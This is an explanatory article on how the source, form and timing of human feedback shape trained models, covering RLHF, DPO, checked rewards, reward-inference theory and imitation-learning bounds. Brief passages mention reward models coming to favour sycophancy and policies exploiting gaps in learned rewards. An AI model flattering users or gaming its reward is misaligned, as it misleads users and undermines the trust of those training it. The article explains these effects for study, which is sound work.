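# How the source and form of human feedback shape what a trained model learns

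## The kinds of human feedback and how systems are trained on them

In machine learning, human feedback is information from people about how a system should behave, which developers use to train it. A person can guide a robot's arm through a task, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or press a thumbs-down button. Developers rely on this feedback when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour in advance. Sound advice, for example, is harder to define than a win at chess. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the system uses to choose its next action or word. One complete run of behaviour, such as a robot's path or a chatbot's full answer, is called a trajectory.

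Most chatbots begin as language models, which developers first train to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers train models on human feedback to try to close this gap. How much the gap closes, and what else the model learns, depends a good deal on who gives the feedback and in what form.

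### One question, six ways of teaching

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "I take lisinopril for my blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect, and taking the two together can strain the kidneys. A teacher could help the chatbot with this question in several ways.

| Form | What the teacher supplies | What the learner must still work out |
|---|---|---|
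| Demonstration (an example of the wanted behaviour) | A complete answer by a pharmacist, which explains the risk and suggests asking about paracetamol | Which parts of the answer matter and which are the writer's habits |
| Correction (a change to something the learner itself did) | The chatbot's own draft, with "yes, that is safe" replaced by a warning about the kidneys | Whether the untouched sentences were good or merely passable |
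| Preference label (a judgement that one output is better) | "Answer B is better than answer A" | Why, and by how much |
| Numerical rating | 4 out of 7 | What cost the answer three points, and whether another rater's 4 means the same |
| Written comment | "Accurate, but you never asked about other medicines" | How to rewrite the answer |
| Curriculum (a chosen order or selection of tasks) | Questions about single drugs first, then pairs of drugs, then patients with several illnesses | The answers themselves |

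The curriculum is the odd one out. It contains no verdict on any answer, so it always works alongside some other signal.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, tried to measure how much each form of feedback contributes. It tested how well the preferences, scores and comments in the HelpSteer3 dataset each recover the annotators' pooled preference. Preference labels alone captured most of the information, and scores and comments added only a little. But the test favors preference labels because its target was also a preference. If a chatbot leaves out the kidney warning, a label showing that answer B won doesn't identify the omission. According to the survey, comments contribute more when the aim is to locate a particular fault.

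### Source, form and timing

The form of a signal is separate from its source, the person or system that supplies it. A preference label on the ibuprofen answers could come from a cardiologist, a contractor without medical training or another language model, and the training file would look the same. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe work by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, issued yes-or-no rewards for the correctness of medical answers. These rewards look like marks against an answer key, but if GPT-4o is systematically wrong about some drug, training will push the model being trained towards the same mistake.

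The instructions given to labellers matter too. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their model hedged on easy questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, for example, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. They had told their labellers to reward epistemic humility and suspected, but did not test, that this led the labellers to favour hedging.

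The last distinction is timing. Active feedback responds to the learner's behaviour or questions, while passive feedback is a fixed record made without regard to the learner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms differently, calling a labeller "active" if they produce behaviour and "passive" if they only watch it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) draws a distinction similar to the first, between feedback on behaviour the teacher observed, such as a correction, and feedback on hypothetical behaviour, such as a demonstration. Observed behaviour comes from the learner's own policy, so researchers call it on-policy data, and they call data from any other source off-policy. The pharmacist's answer is off-policy, and it may never address the errors this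 chatbot tends to make. Preference labels are active if they compare the current model's answers, and passive if they are a stored set of comparisons between other models' answers.

Active feedback also lets the learner use a teacher's time well. Liu and colleagues show that, under the usual statistical model of comparisons, the information in a comparison depends on how different the two answers are and on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the first answer. With the difference held fixed, a comparison that could go either way with equal probability gives about five times as much information as one in which the person would pick the first answer 95% of the time. A passive dataset may contain many comparisons with such predictable outcomes.

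### Copying examples and maximising a reward

Developers have two basic ways of turning these signals into a policy. The simpler is supervised fine-tuning, in which they train an existing model further to copy example answers by raising the probability it assigns to each successive word. Standard fine-tuning gives every word equal weight, so "kidneys" counts no more than a word in the pharmacist's favourite opening phrase.

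The alternative is to let the model produce its own answers, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely. The model has to find good answers before training can reinforce them, so it needs exploration, which means trying behaviour that nobody has shown it.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) illustrates the difference between imitating people and maximising a reward with the example of repairing faulty code. A model that copies human repairs makes small, human-looking changes that do not reliably work. A model that maximises a reward for correct code gets more repairs right, but the reward does not encourage it to keep the human-like structure. The paper combines the two signals. Alongside the policy, it trains a second model to tell the policy's output from human demonstrations, and it rewards the policy for output that is correct and hard to tell from a human's.

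Developers must convert a written comment into an example or a score before they can train a model on it. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) converts comments into examples. The model writes several revisions of its answer based on the comment, a scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the comment, and the developers fine-tune the model on that revision. *RLBFF* (2025) instead extracts yes-or-no principles from comments, such as whether the information is accurate, and trains a model to judge whether an answer satisfies them.

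### The RLHF pipeline

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a policy to score well on a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to predict how highly people would rate an output. The modern version dates from 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. Its best-known early application to a general-purpose language model is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from the company's GPT-3 in 2022. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

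The contractors first wrote demonstrations, or example answers, for about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 to copy the answers.

Next came the comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the models, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model on these pairs to take in a prompt and an answer and put out a single number. The link between such numbers and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

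P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a person chooses A. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. To fix the scale, the InstructGPT team set the average score of the demonstrations to zero. The formula also assumes that everyone shares one set of scores. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had a single labeller for cost reasons. A common refinement multiplies the difference in scores by a rationality parameter, β, which represents how reliably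 a person chooses the better option. When β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option.

In the final step the contractors dropped out. The policy answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy a little at a time. The core objective was to make the following as large as possible:

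E[r(x, y)] − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is the policy π's answer, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The starting model, here the one from the first step, is π₀. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y given prompt x. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The optimisation strength λ sets how hard training pushes the policy towards high reward and away from its starting point. Papers often write β or τ for 1/λ. The main InstructGPT models were trained with one more term, which kept up their performance on ordinary text.

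Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(λ r(x, y)). If the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when λ = 1 and about 148 times as likely when λ = 5. An answer that the starting model would never give still has zero probability, however high its score.

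The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. It was trained on one collection of answers, and a policy trained to score highly may drift towards answers unlike any in that collection, where the estimate is least reliable. The penalty cannot correct faults in the labels themselves. If labellers prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will favour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

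Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes the exact solution into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Basic DPO uses a stored set of comparisons, so it is passive in the sense above. With PPO, the learner does get feedback on its current behaviour, but from a reward model that stands in for the contractors.

Human evaluators preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They also preferred the model trained with the full pipeline to one trained only on demonstrations, the first step. This suggests that comparisons added something that demonstrations had not, but the later steps also used more prompts and more labelling, so the improvement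 may not be due to the form of feedback alone.

Ouyang and colleagues say their model was trained on the preferences of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. When the team trained reward models on four-fifths of the contractors, the models predicted those contractors' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining contractors' with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that one such contractor can stand in for another, but it is little evidence of how well the models would predict the preferences of a different group, such as cardiologists.

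### Automatically checked rewards

For some tasks, the reward can come from a program that tests the answer, for example against a known solution. The research literature calls these automatically checked rewards "verifiable rewards". *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the method as RLHF with one change, in which the reward model is replaced by a function that returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek used this kind of grader to evaluate its reasoning model, with a program that takes the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the correct one (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). People still choose the problems and decide what counts as correct.

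A checker is cheap, gives the same score every time, and has fewer gaps for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore advises developers to make a task checkable if they can. Liu and colleagues note that the label noise largely goes away, but correct answers may be so rare that the learner seldom receives a reward. Checkers also measure only a narrow part of quality. A checker could mark a multiple-choice question on drug interactions, but it could not judge whether a worried patient would understand a reply about ibuprofen.

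DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows what automatic checks can miss. This early version of R1 was trained without demonstrations, using only rewards for correct answers and a required format. Its reasoning improved throughout training, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). DeepSeek therefore alternated between training on examples and training with rewards for the released R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes a stage of reasoning training with only rule-based rewards, followed by supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers. DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last stage, and kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning.

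More recent pipelines add rubrics, which split the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion and a formula combines the results, so much depends on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes. For the ibuprofen question, one criterion might be whether the answer mentions the kidneys, while a few lines of code check its length. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) builds its reward from both kinds of check, and cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, among others, as signs that large developers now use similar components.

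How best to combine learned reward models with checkers is unsettled. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models on checkable questions and open-ended chat together. In some runs a learned reward model scored everything, and in others a checker scored the checkable questions. Using the reward model for everything kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in chat. When the checkable questions came from the web, the split arrangement did worse on open-ended benchmarks. These results fit poorly with the advice to use a checker wherever possible, but no person gave feedback during these runs, and a language model judges the chat benchmarks.

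### What each kind of evidence can settle

The solution to the RLHF objective is exact for the objective as written, but a mathematical derivation can't show whether a tired contractor chooses between answers the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one thing, such as whether the feedback is demonstrations or comparisons, and attribute the difference in the trained model to that change. However, these experiments often use a simulated teacher instead of a person. Kaufmann and colleagues note that many studies test new RLHF methods this way, probably because people are slow to answer and vary in reliability. A simulated teacher that follows the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly gives an unfair advantage to any method that assumes that formula.

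Studies of annotators observe real people and show how far they agree, what they overlook and how the wording of a question changes their choices. These studies alone cannot show who is right, because a whole panel may prefer the same confident but mistaken answer about ibuprofen. They also don't show how much of an annotator's bias the model retains after training.

Researchers can observe the effects of feedback among people with real headaches and prescriptions only by studying products in use. But users who volunteer a rating are not a random sample. Metz and colleagues point out that people tend to give an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down when they have a strong reaction. Companies also tend to change several parts of a system in one update, so outsiders can seldom tell which change altered its behaviour.

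## Theory: what each kind of feedback reveals about the goal

Every signal described so far is evidence about what a person wants. Theorists represent what the person wants as a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to better trajectories, and ask which reward functions remain plausible after a given piece of feedback. A robot that has inferred its teacher's reward function can plan a new path when someone moves the furniture, provided the inference was right, while a robot that only copies the teacher's path cannot adapt. The results below are mostly proofs, or simulations in which a program acts as the teacher.

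### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one way to read almost any kind of feedback. They treat it as a choice from a set of options, in which the person is more likely to pick options with higher reward:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, r(c) is the reward of the trajectory it stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. β is the rationality parameter, as before, and with two options the expression reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. Jeon and colleagues show that if we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average, the general expression describes those choices while assuming as little else as possible. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

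To use the formula, a designer has to say what the options were and which trajectory each one stands for.

| Feedback | The options | The trajectories they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Those two trajectories |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Those trajectories |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot at that moment | The robot's own path, bent smoothly through the new point |
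| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the path the robot was about to take |

Switching a robot off is informative because the person could have let it carry on. The learner can infer that standing still was probably better than whatever the robot was about to do. Jeon and colleagues similarly read a punishment as a choice of the trajectory the person expected over the one they got, citing evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations.

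A comparison is the only kind of feedback in which the person sees all the options. A pharmacist who writes an answer about ibuprofen has implicitly chosen it over every other answer they could have written, but nobody recorded which ones they considered. Implicit options let the person search a set too large to display, but the learner may be wrong about what was in that set.

### A worked example

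Jeon and colleagues illustrate their account with a robot that has to reach a goal near a rug. In a simplified version, the learner initially treats two hypotheses as equally likely. Under H1, walking round the rug is worth 1 and every other route is worth 0. Under H2, the person doesn't care about the rug and all routes are worth 0.

Suppose β = 1 and the person chooses the route round the rug over one alternative. The probability of that choice is e/(e + 1), or 73%, under H1 and 50% under H2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H1 rises to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.50), or 59%.

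If the person demonstrates the same route, and the learner treats this as a choice among ten routes, the probability of seeing it is e/(e + 9), or 23%, under H1 and 10% under H2. The probability of H1 rises to 70%. The demonstration is stronger evidence because a person who didn't care would rarely pick that route out of ten.

| Probability of H1 after the person chooses the route round the rug | β = 1 | β = 3 |
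|---|---|---|
| Over one alternative | 59% | 66% |
| Out of ten routes | 70% | 87% |

### When the learner is wrong about the options

If the demonstrator knew of only two routes but the learner assumes there were ten, the learner ends up with 70% confidence in H1, when the person's choice justifies only 59%. With β = 3, its confidence is 87% when it should be 66%.

More demonstrations can make this worse. Say the person doesn't care about the rug and, over ten crossings, takes each of the two known routes five times. A learner that assumes the right options would lower its confidence in H1 to 23%. The learner that assumes ten routes reaches 97% confidence in H1, because the person goes round the rug on five of the ten crossings and it expects an indifferent person to do so only once in ten.

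*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives an everyday example. A shop stocks two packs of peanuts, but a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

The three researchers also simulated demonstrators and learners with mismatched options in small grid worlds containing lava. In the typical run, the mismatch did not reduce the learner's reward. The largest losses came when each side had options the other lacked and only the learner believed the best option was available. In another simulation, the demonstrator considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which went through lava. The learner assumed that the demonstrator had also considered and rejected a lava-free route that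 stopped short of the goal, so it drew badly wrong conclusions about the reward.

In the randomised simulations, learners that assumed too many options tended to be less confident than they should have been, the opposite of what happened in the rug example. The direction of the error depends on what the extra options are like. If the eight extra routes also went round the rug, and so were worth 1 under H1, the demonstration would raise the probability of H1 only to 52% instead of the correct 59%. A designer who is unsure which options people considered therefore can't be sure whether the learner will be overconfident or underconfident.

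### Demonstrations against comparisons

Demonstrations look more informative than comparisons in the rug example, and also in Jeon and colleagues' fuller version of it. There, a comparison between a route round the rug and a route over it rules out reward functions that favour walking on the rug. The comparison doesn't show whether reaching the goal is good, because both routes end there. A single demonstration rules out the same reward functions and also those under which the goal is bad, since the person could have stopped elsewhere.

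Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They prove that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible reward functions than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

The two results answer different questions, as the ten routes show. One perfect demonstration establishes that the route shown is at least as good as each of the other nine, while one comparison covers only a single pair. But if there is one best route, further perfect demonstrations from the same starting point add nothing, whereas further comparisons can rank the other nine routes against each other. If someone were willing to compare enough of the 45 possible pairs, the answers could establish everything that demonstrations do, and more.

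The proof also relies on strong assumptions: the teacher never makes a mistake, the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, and the teacher can compare any two trajectories, even ones with different starting points. The result for corrections depends on this last assumption. Larian and colleagues define a correction as a better trajectory from the same starting point as the robot's own, so if every trajectory starts in the same place, unlimited corrections cover the same pairs as unlimited comparisons, and comparisons lose their advantage.

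A chatbot's starting point is the prompt. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers only against other answers to the same prompt. To meet the assumption, they would also have had to compare answers to different prompts, such as a good answer about ibuprofen and a good answer about cannonballs.

Comparisons still have an advantage over demonstrations when there is a single starting point, but there the advantage consists of knowing how inferior trajectories rank. The claim that the advantage is strict in every case also depends on an assumption in the appendix that at least one comparison has an answer the other kind of feedback doesn't already imply. This is close to assuming the conclusion. Unlimited comparisons do at least as well even without this assumption.

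The ranking was different when feedback was limited. Larian and colleagues simulated a teacher who gave between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback in one small grid world. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity about the goal however much feedback the teacher gave, and comparisons came close only at about 15 pieces or more. Jeon and colleagues found a compatible pattern when they let a simulated learner choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were more useful early on, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning.

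Both simulations used teachers who made no mistakes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that comparisons are the more informative of the two kinds of feedback when people choose unreliably, even if β is the same for both.

In the rug example, the 70% figure applies only if the person demonstrates the route round the rug. With β = 1, someone who wants the robot off the rug will demonstrate that route only 23% of the time, and a demonstration of any other route lowers the probability of H1 only to 46%. The learner therefore learns very little from most demonstrations. In a comparison, the same person picks the route round the rug 73% of the time, and the opposite choice lowers the probability of H1 to 35%.

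Averaged over what the person might do, the comparison provides 0.041 bits of information and the demonstration 0.023, where one bit would settle the question completely. With β = 3, the demonstration provides more information than the comparison, 0.29 bits versus 0.21. So the usual advice to start with demonstrations and refine with comparisons depends on having demonstrators who are good at the task.

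### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Some facts about the reward cannot be learned from a given kind of feedback, no matter how much of it people provide. The data narrow the reward down to a set of candidates but can never distinguish between them, which is called partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains undetermined for several kinds of feedback in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

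| Unlimited supply of | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | How bad the inferior actions are |
| Imperfect demonstrations that follow the choice formula, with β known | How the reward divides between the steps of a route, or between the chance outcomes of one action |
| Error-free comparisons | The overall scale of the rewards and, in some environments, the relative sizes of the gaps between them |
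| Imperfect comparisons of trajectories and parts of trajectories that follow the choice formula, with β known | Only the reward for events that cannot happen |

People who make mistakes can reveal more about the goal than people who don't. If a person always picks the better route, we learn only the order of the routes, but if they make more mistakes when two routes are close in value, we can also learn how close the routes are. For example, if someone with β = 1 picks one route over another 73% of the time, the routes must differ in value by 1.

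This depends heavily on the choice formula being right and on knowing β. Only the product β × r appears in the formula, so the same 73% would fit a more reliable person with β = 2 and a gap of 0.5. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other patterns of error would not reveal the size of the gap at all.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward. If a robot only has to take the best route across the same room, the feedback doesn't have to show whether the worst route is worth −5 or −500. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback are sufficient in that setting.

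Error-free comparisons may not reveal enough about the goal when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a person ranks a quick crossing above a slow one, and a slow crossing above a fall. A robot can't tell from that ranking whether to cross slowly or try a shortcut that ends in a quick crossing half the time and a fall the other half. The answer depends on how much worse the fall is.

More of the ambiguity matters when the environment changes. For example, the robot might slip half the time on a polished floor. One candidate reward function gives −2 for a slip and 0 for staying upright, and another gives −1 in both cases. Both average −1 on that floor, so a demonstrator would behave identically under either, and no number of demonstrations there would be enough to distinguish the two. In a new building where the robot slips nine times in ten, the averages become −1.8 and −1. If a detour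 gives a reward of −1.5, the robot should take it under the first reward function and cross the floor under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If feedback leaves open how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, the learned reward may be wrong by any amount in a new environment where those outcomes have different probabilities. The proof applies when the reward can depend on the outcome as well as the action. Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations here, because a person can compare a crossing with a slip to one without.

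Combining kinds of feedback helps when each reveals something about the goal that the others don't. Skalse and colleagues also prove this, but add that most kinds have similar gaps if they all come from one environment. More varied environments may therefore help more than more varied feedback. Larian and colleagues prove a similar theorem, that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some of the reward undetermined if another environment has trade-offs that never arise in the first. For example, feedback given in a flat without stairs can't teach a robot how much to avoid them.

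### Misjudging how reliable people are

These inferences need a value for β, which designers often set to 1 or leave out. Ghosal and colleagues studied what happens when the value is wrong and found that overestimating people's reliability is much more harmful than underestimating it.

Suppose H1 is true, but in a comparison the person picks the route across the rug by mistake. A learner that assumes β = 1 lowers its confidence in H1 from 50% to 35%. One that assumes β = 3 lowers it to 9%, and one that assumes β = 10 lowers it to about 0.01%. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. A learner that assumes β = 0.1 lowers its confidence only to 49%, but a correct choice would raise it only to 51%, so a learner that assumes a low β learns slowly.

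The paper also includes a proposition that is false as stated: if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains a best fit to the feedback whatever β the learner assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the rug example is a counterexample. If H2 is true, every route is equally good, so the person cannot make a mistake. But if they choose the route round the rug, H1 fits better than H2 at any β above zero. The advice to guess low therefore depends on the argument about mistakes and on the simulations, which do support it.

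A low guess for β also causes problems when the learner chooses which feedback to ask for. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were unreliable demonstrators (β = 0.1) but excellent at comparisons (β = 10). A learner that assumed β = 1 for everything chose worse questions and inferred the reward less accurately.

People also make systematic mistakes, which no value of β describes exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard models of demonstrators are well known to be wrong in most applications. Estimating β from a person's behaviour can still help. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it improved the inferred reward when demonstrators were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments of an experience, but not when they were over-optimistic about their chances. It seldom worked as well as knowing the exact bias. A study with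 seven real users also favoured estimating β for demonstrations.

### Showing a task and doing it

The choice formula describes a demonstrator who is doing the task as well as they can, but someone who is trying to teach may behave differently. Suppose the shortest route across the room misses the rug. A person who just wants to get across will often take that route. A person who wants the robot to learn about the rug may take a longer route that stays conspicuously far from it, because that teaches the robot better. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho and colleagues, is named for this distinction.

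The same path should therefore change the learner's beliefs by different amounts depending on why the person took it. The figures below are invented for illustration, and the learner again starts at 50%.

| | Takes the detour if the rug matters | Takes the detour if it doesn't | Belief that the rug matters after a detour | After the short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 50% | 25% | 67% | 40% |
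| Teaching | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The last column shows that a teacher also conveys information by what they leave out. If the person is teaching and takes the short route, the learner can infer that the rug doesn't matter, because the person would otherwise have made a detour. Jeon and colleagues describe the same reasoning about instructions. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but it can infer that the person doesn't want that, because they would have said so. Similarly, when an adult shows a child one function of a toy, the child may conclude that the toy has no others.

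This reasoning goes wrong when the person isn't teaching. The title of Milli and Dragan's *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* refers to the learner's problem of telling whether a person is teaching or just doing the task. With the figures above, suppose the rug does matter but the person is just crossing the room, and takes the detour half the time. A learner that expects teaching multiplies its odds that the rug matters by nine after each detour and divides them by nine after each short route. On average these changes cancel, so it never learns that the rug matters. A learner that expects someone doing the task does learn this, but slowly.

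The opposite mistake is milder. If the person is teaching but the learner assumes they are just doing the task, the learner still becomes more than 99% confident after seeing nine detours in ten crossings. On these figures, a learner that doesn't know the person's intention does better to assume they are just doing the task.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in simulations where a person could either correct a robot or switch it off. The choice itself can be informative, because if the person switched the robot off when they could have corrected it, probably no available correction was good enough. Learners that treated the choice as informative did better when the simulated person had chosen deliberately, but they formed badly wrong beliefs and behaved worse when the person had chosen at random. Misjudging how deliberate the person was did little harm as long as the person had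 been at least moderately deliberate, so the researchers suggest ignoring the choice only when people seem to pick their form of feedback carelessly.

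## Theory: how errors grow under copying, correction and reward

A learner can also copy what the teacher does without working out what the teacher wants. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, and supervised fine-tuning is the same method applied to a language model. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a system will meet the same kinds of input in use as in training. This is reasonable for a program that sorts photographs, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it sees next. But a robot's steering changes what its camera sees, and each word a chatbot writes becomes part of the text it has to continue.

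*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from Super Mario Bros. The teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The model trained to copy it often got stuck right against one, and no demonstration showed how to get out. More demonstrations didn't help, because the planner never got stuck. A chatbot that wrongly opens an answer about ibuprofen with "Yes, that is safe" has a similar problem if it learned from pharmacists who never had to correct such an opening.

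### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a task with T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the copy would choose a different action from the teacher, measured in the situations the teacher visits. Then:

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the teacher + T²ε

The analysis assumes the teacher is deterministic, meaning they always act the same way in the same situation. It makes no assumptions about what happens after a mistake, so it must allow for the possibility that one mistake ruins everything that follows.

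Suppose a task has 100 steps and the learner has a 1% chance of slipping at each. If the learner fails every step from its first slip onward, it gets step t right only if it hasn't slipped in the first t steps, which has probability 0.99^t. Summing 1 − 0.99^t over the 100 steps shows that it fails about 37 steps on average. If it instead recovers after one step, it fails an average of 100 × 0.01, or 1 step. The slip rate is the same in both cases, so testing how often the learner agrees with the teacher on the teacher's own states would not distinguish them.

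| Expected steps lost | 100-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1% slips, no recovery | 37 | 114 |
| 0.1% slips, no recovery | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| 1% slips, recovery after one step | 1 | 2 |

When slips are rare, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss, matching the bound's quadratic growth. At a 1% slip rate, the loss only triples, because a run can't lose more steps than it has.

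For 100 steps and 1% slips, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 steps, not 37. A copy can lose that many. If it always slips on the first step but would agree with the teacher at the other 99, its average error rate is also 1%, and it loses all 100 steps.

### DAgger: labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

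1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included, while a program records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The developers add the new labels to the dataset and train a new policy on all of it.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

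The labels are active feedback on on-policy data, so they cover the situations in which this learner needs help. In the early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the dataset with situations it will soon stop reaching.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of DAgger's policies is guaranteed to have a total cost no higher than the expert's plus uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations that arose during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover in one step, u = 1, and in the 100-step example uTε is 1. If a mistake ruins the rest of the run even for the expert, u can be 100, which brings uTε back to 100. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on the expert being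 able to recover from mistakes.

The proof also requires a training method whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that such bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data. Ross and colleagues do prove a version for a limited number of runs per round, but the number of rounds required grows with the square of uT.

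One test of DAgger used a human expert in a kart-racing game, where the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. When the model simply copied the expert's laps, adding more laps didn't help because they were so alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. At about 1,000 images a lap, that is roughly 15,000 labelled images to learn to steer at a fixed speed round one track.

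Labelling also becomes hard for the expert when control constantly switches between their actions and the policy's, because *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that this makes the system oscillate. The HG-DAgger variant lets the expert decide when to take over and when to hand control back. This saves effort, but the expert corrects only the problems they notice.

Labels are much easier to get when the teacher is another model. *The Blindfolded Controller* (Khan, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher model that reads a description of the situation, chooses an action from a list, and can label any state on request. Its labels can still be wrong. In a simulated Moon landing, the teacher landed successfully in 18 of 20 attempts.

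### The case for plain copying

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the copy's error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how large the loss is after n demonstrations. They studied copying with the logarithmic loss, the loss that standard fine-tuning uses, and proved that under certain conditions the expected shortfall in reward is at most:

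8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The task's length, T, doesn't appear in the bound, so if the only reward is a single point for success (R = 1), the bound is the same for short and long tasks. If every step can earn a point, R = T and the bound grows in proportion to the length, as DAgger's does when mistakes are recoverable.

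The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. The copy and the teacher are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever is in control. Only runs with a disagreement can lose reward, and each loses at most R. If 10% of runs contain a disagreement, the copy loses at most 10% of the available reward on average, whether the runs last 100 steps or 200.

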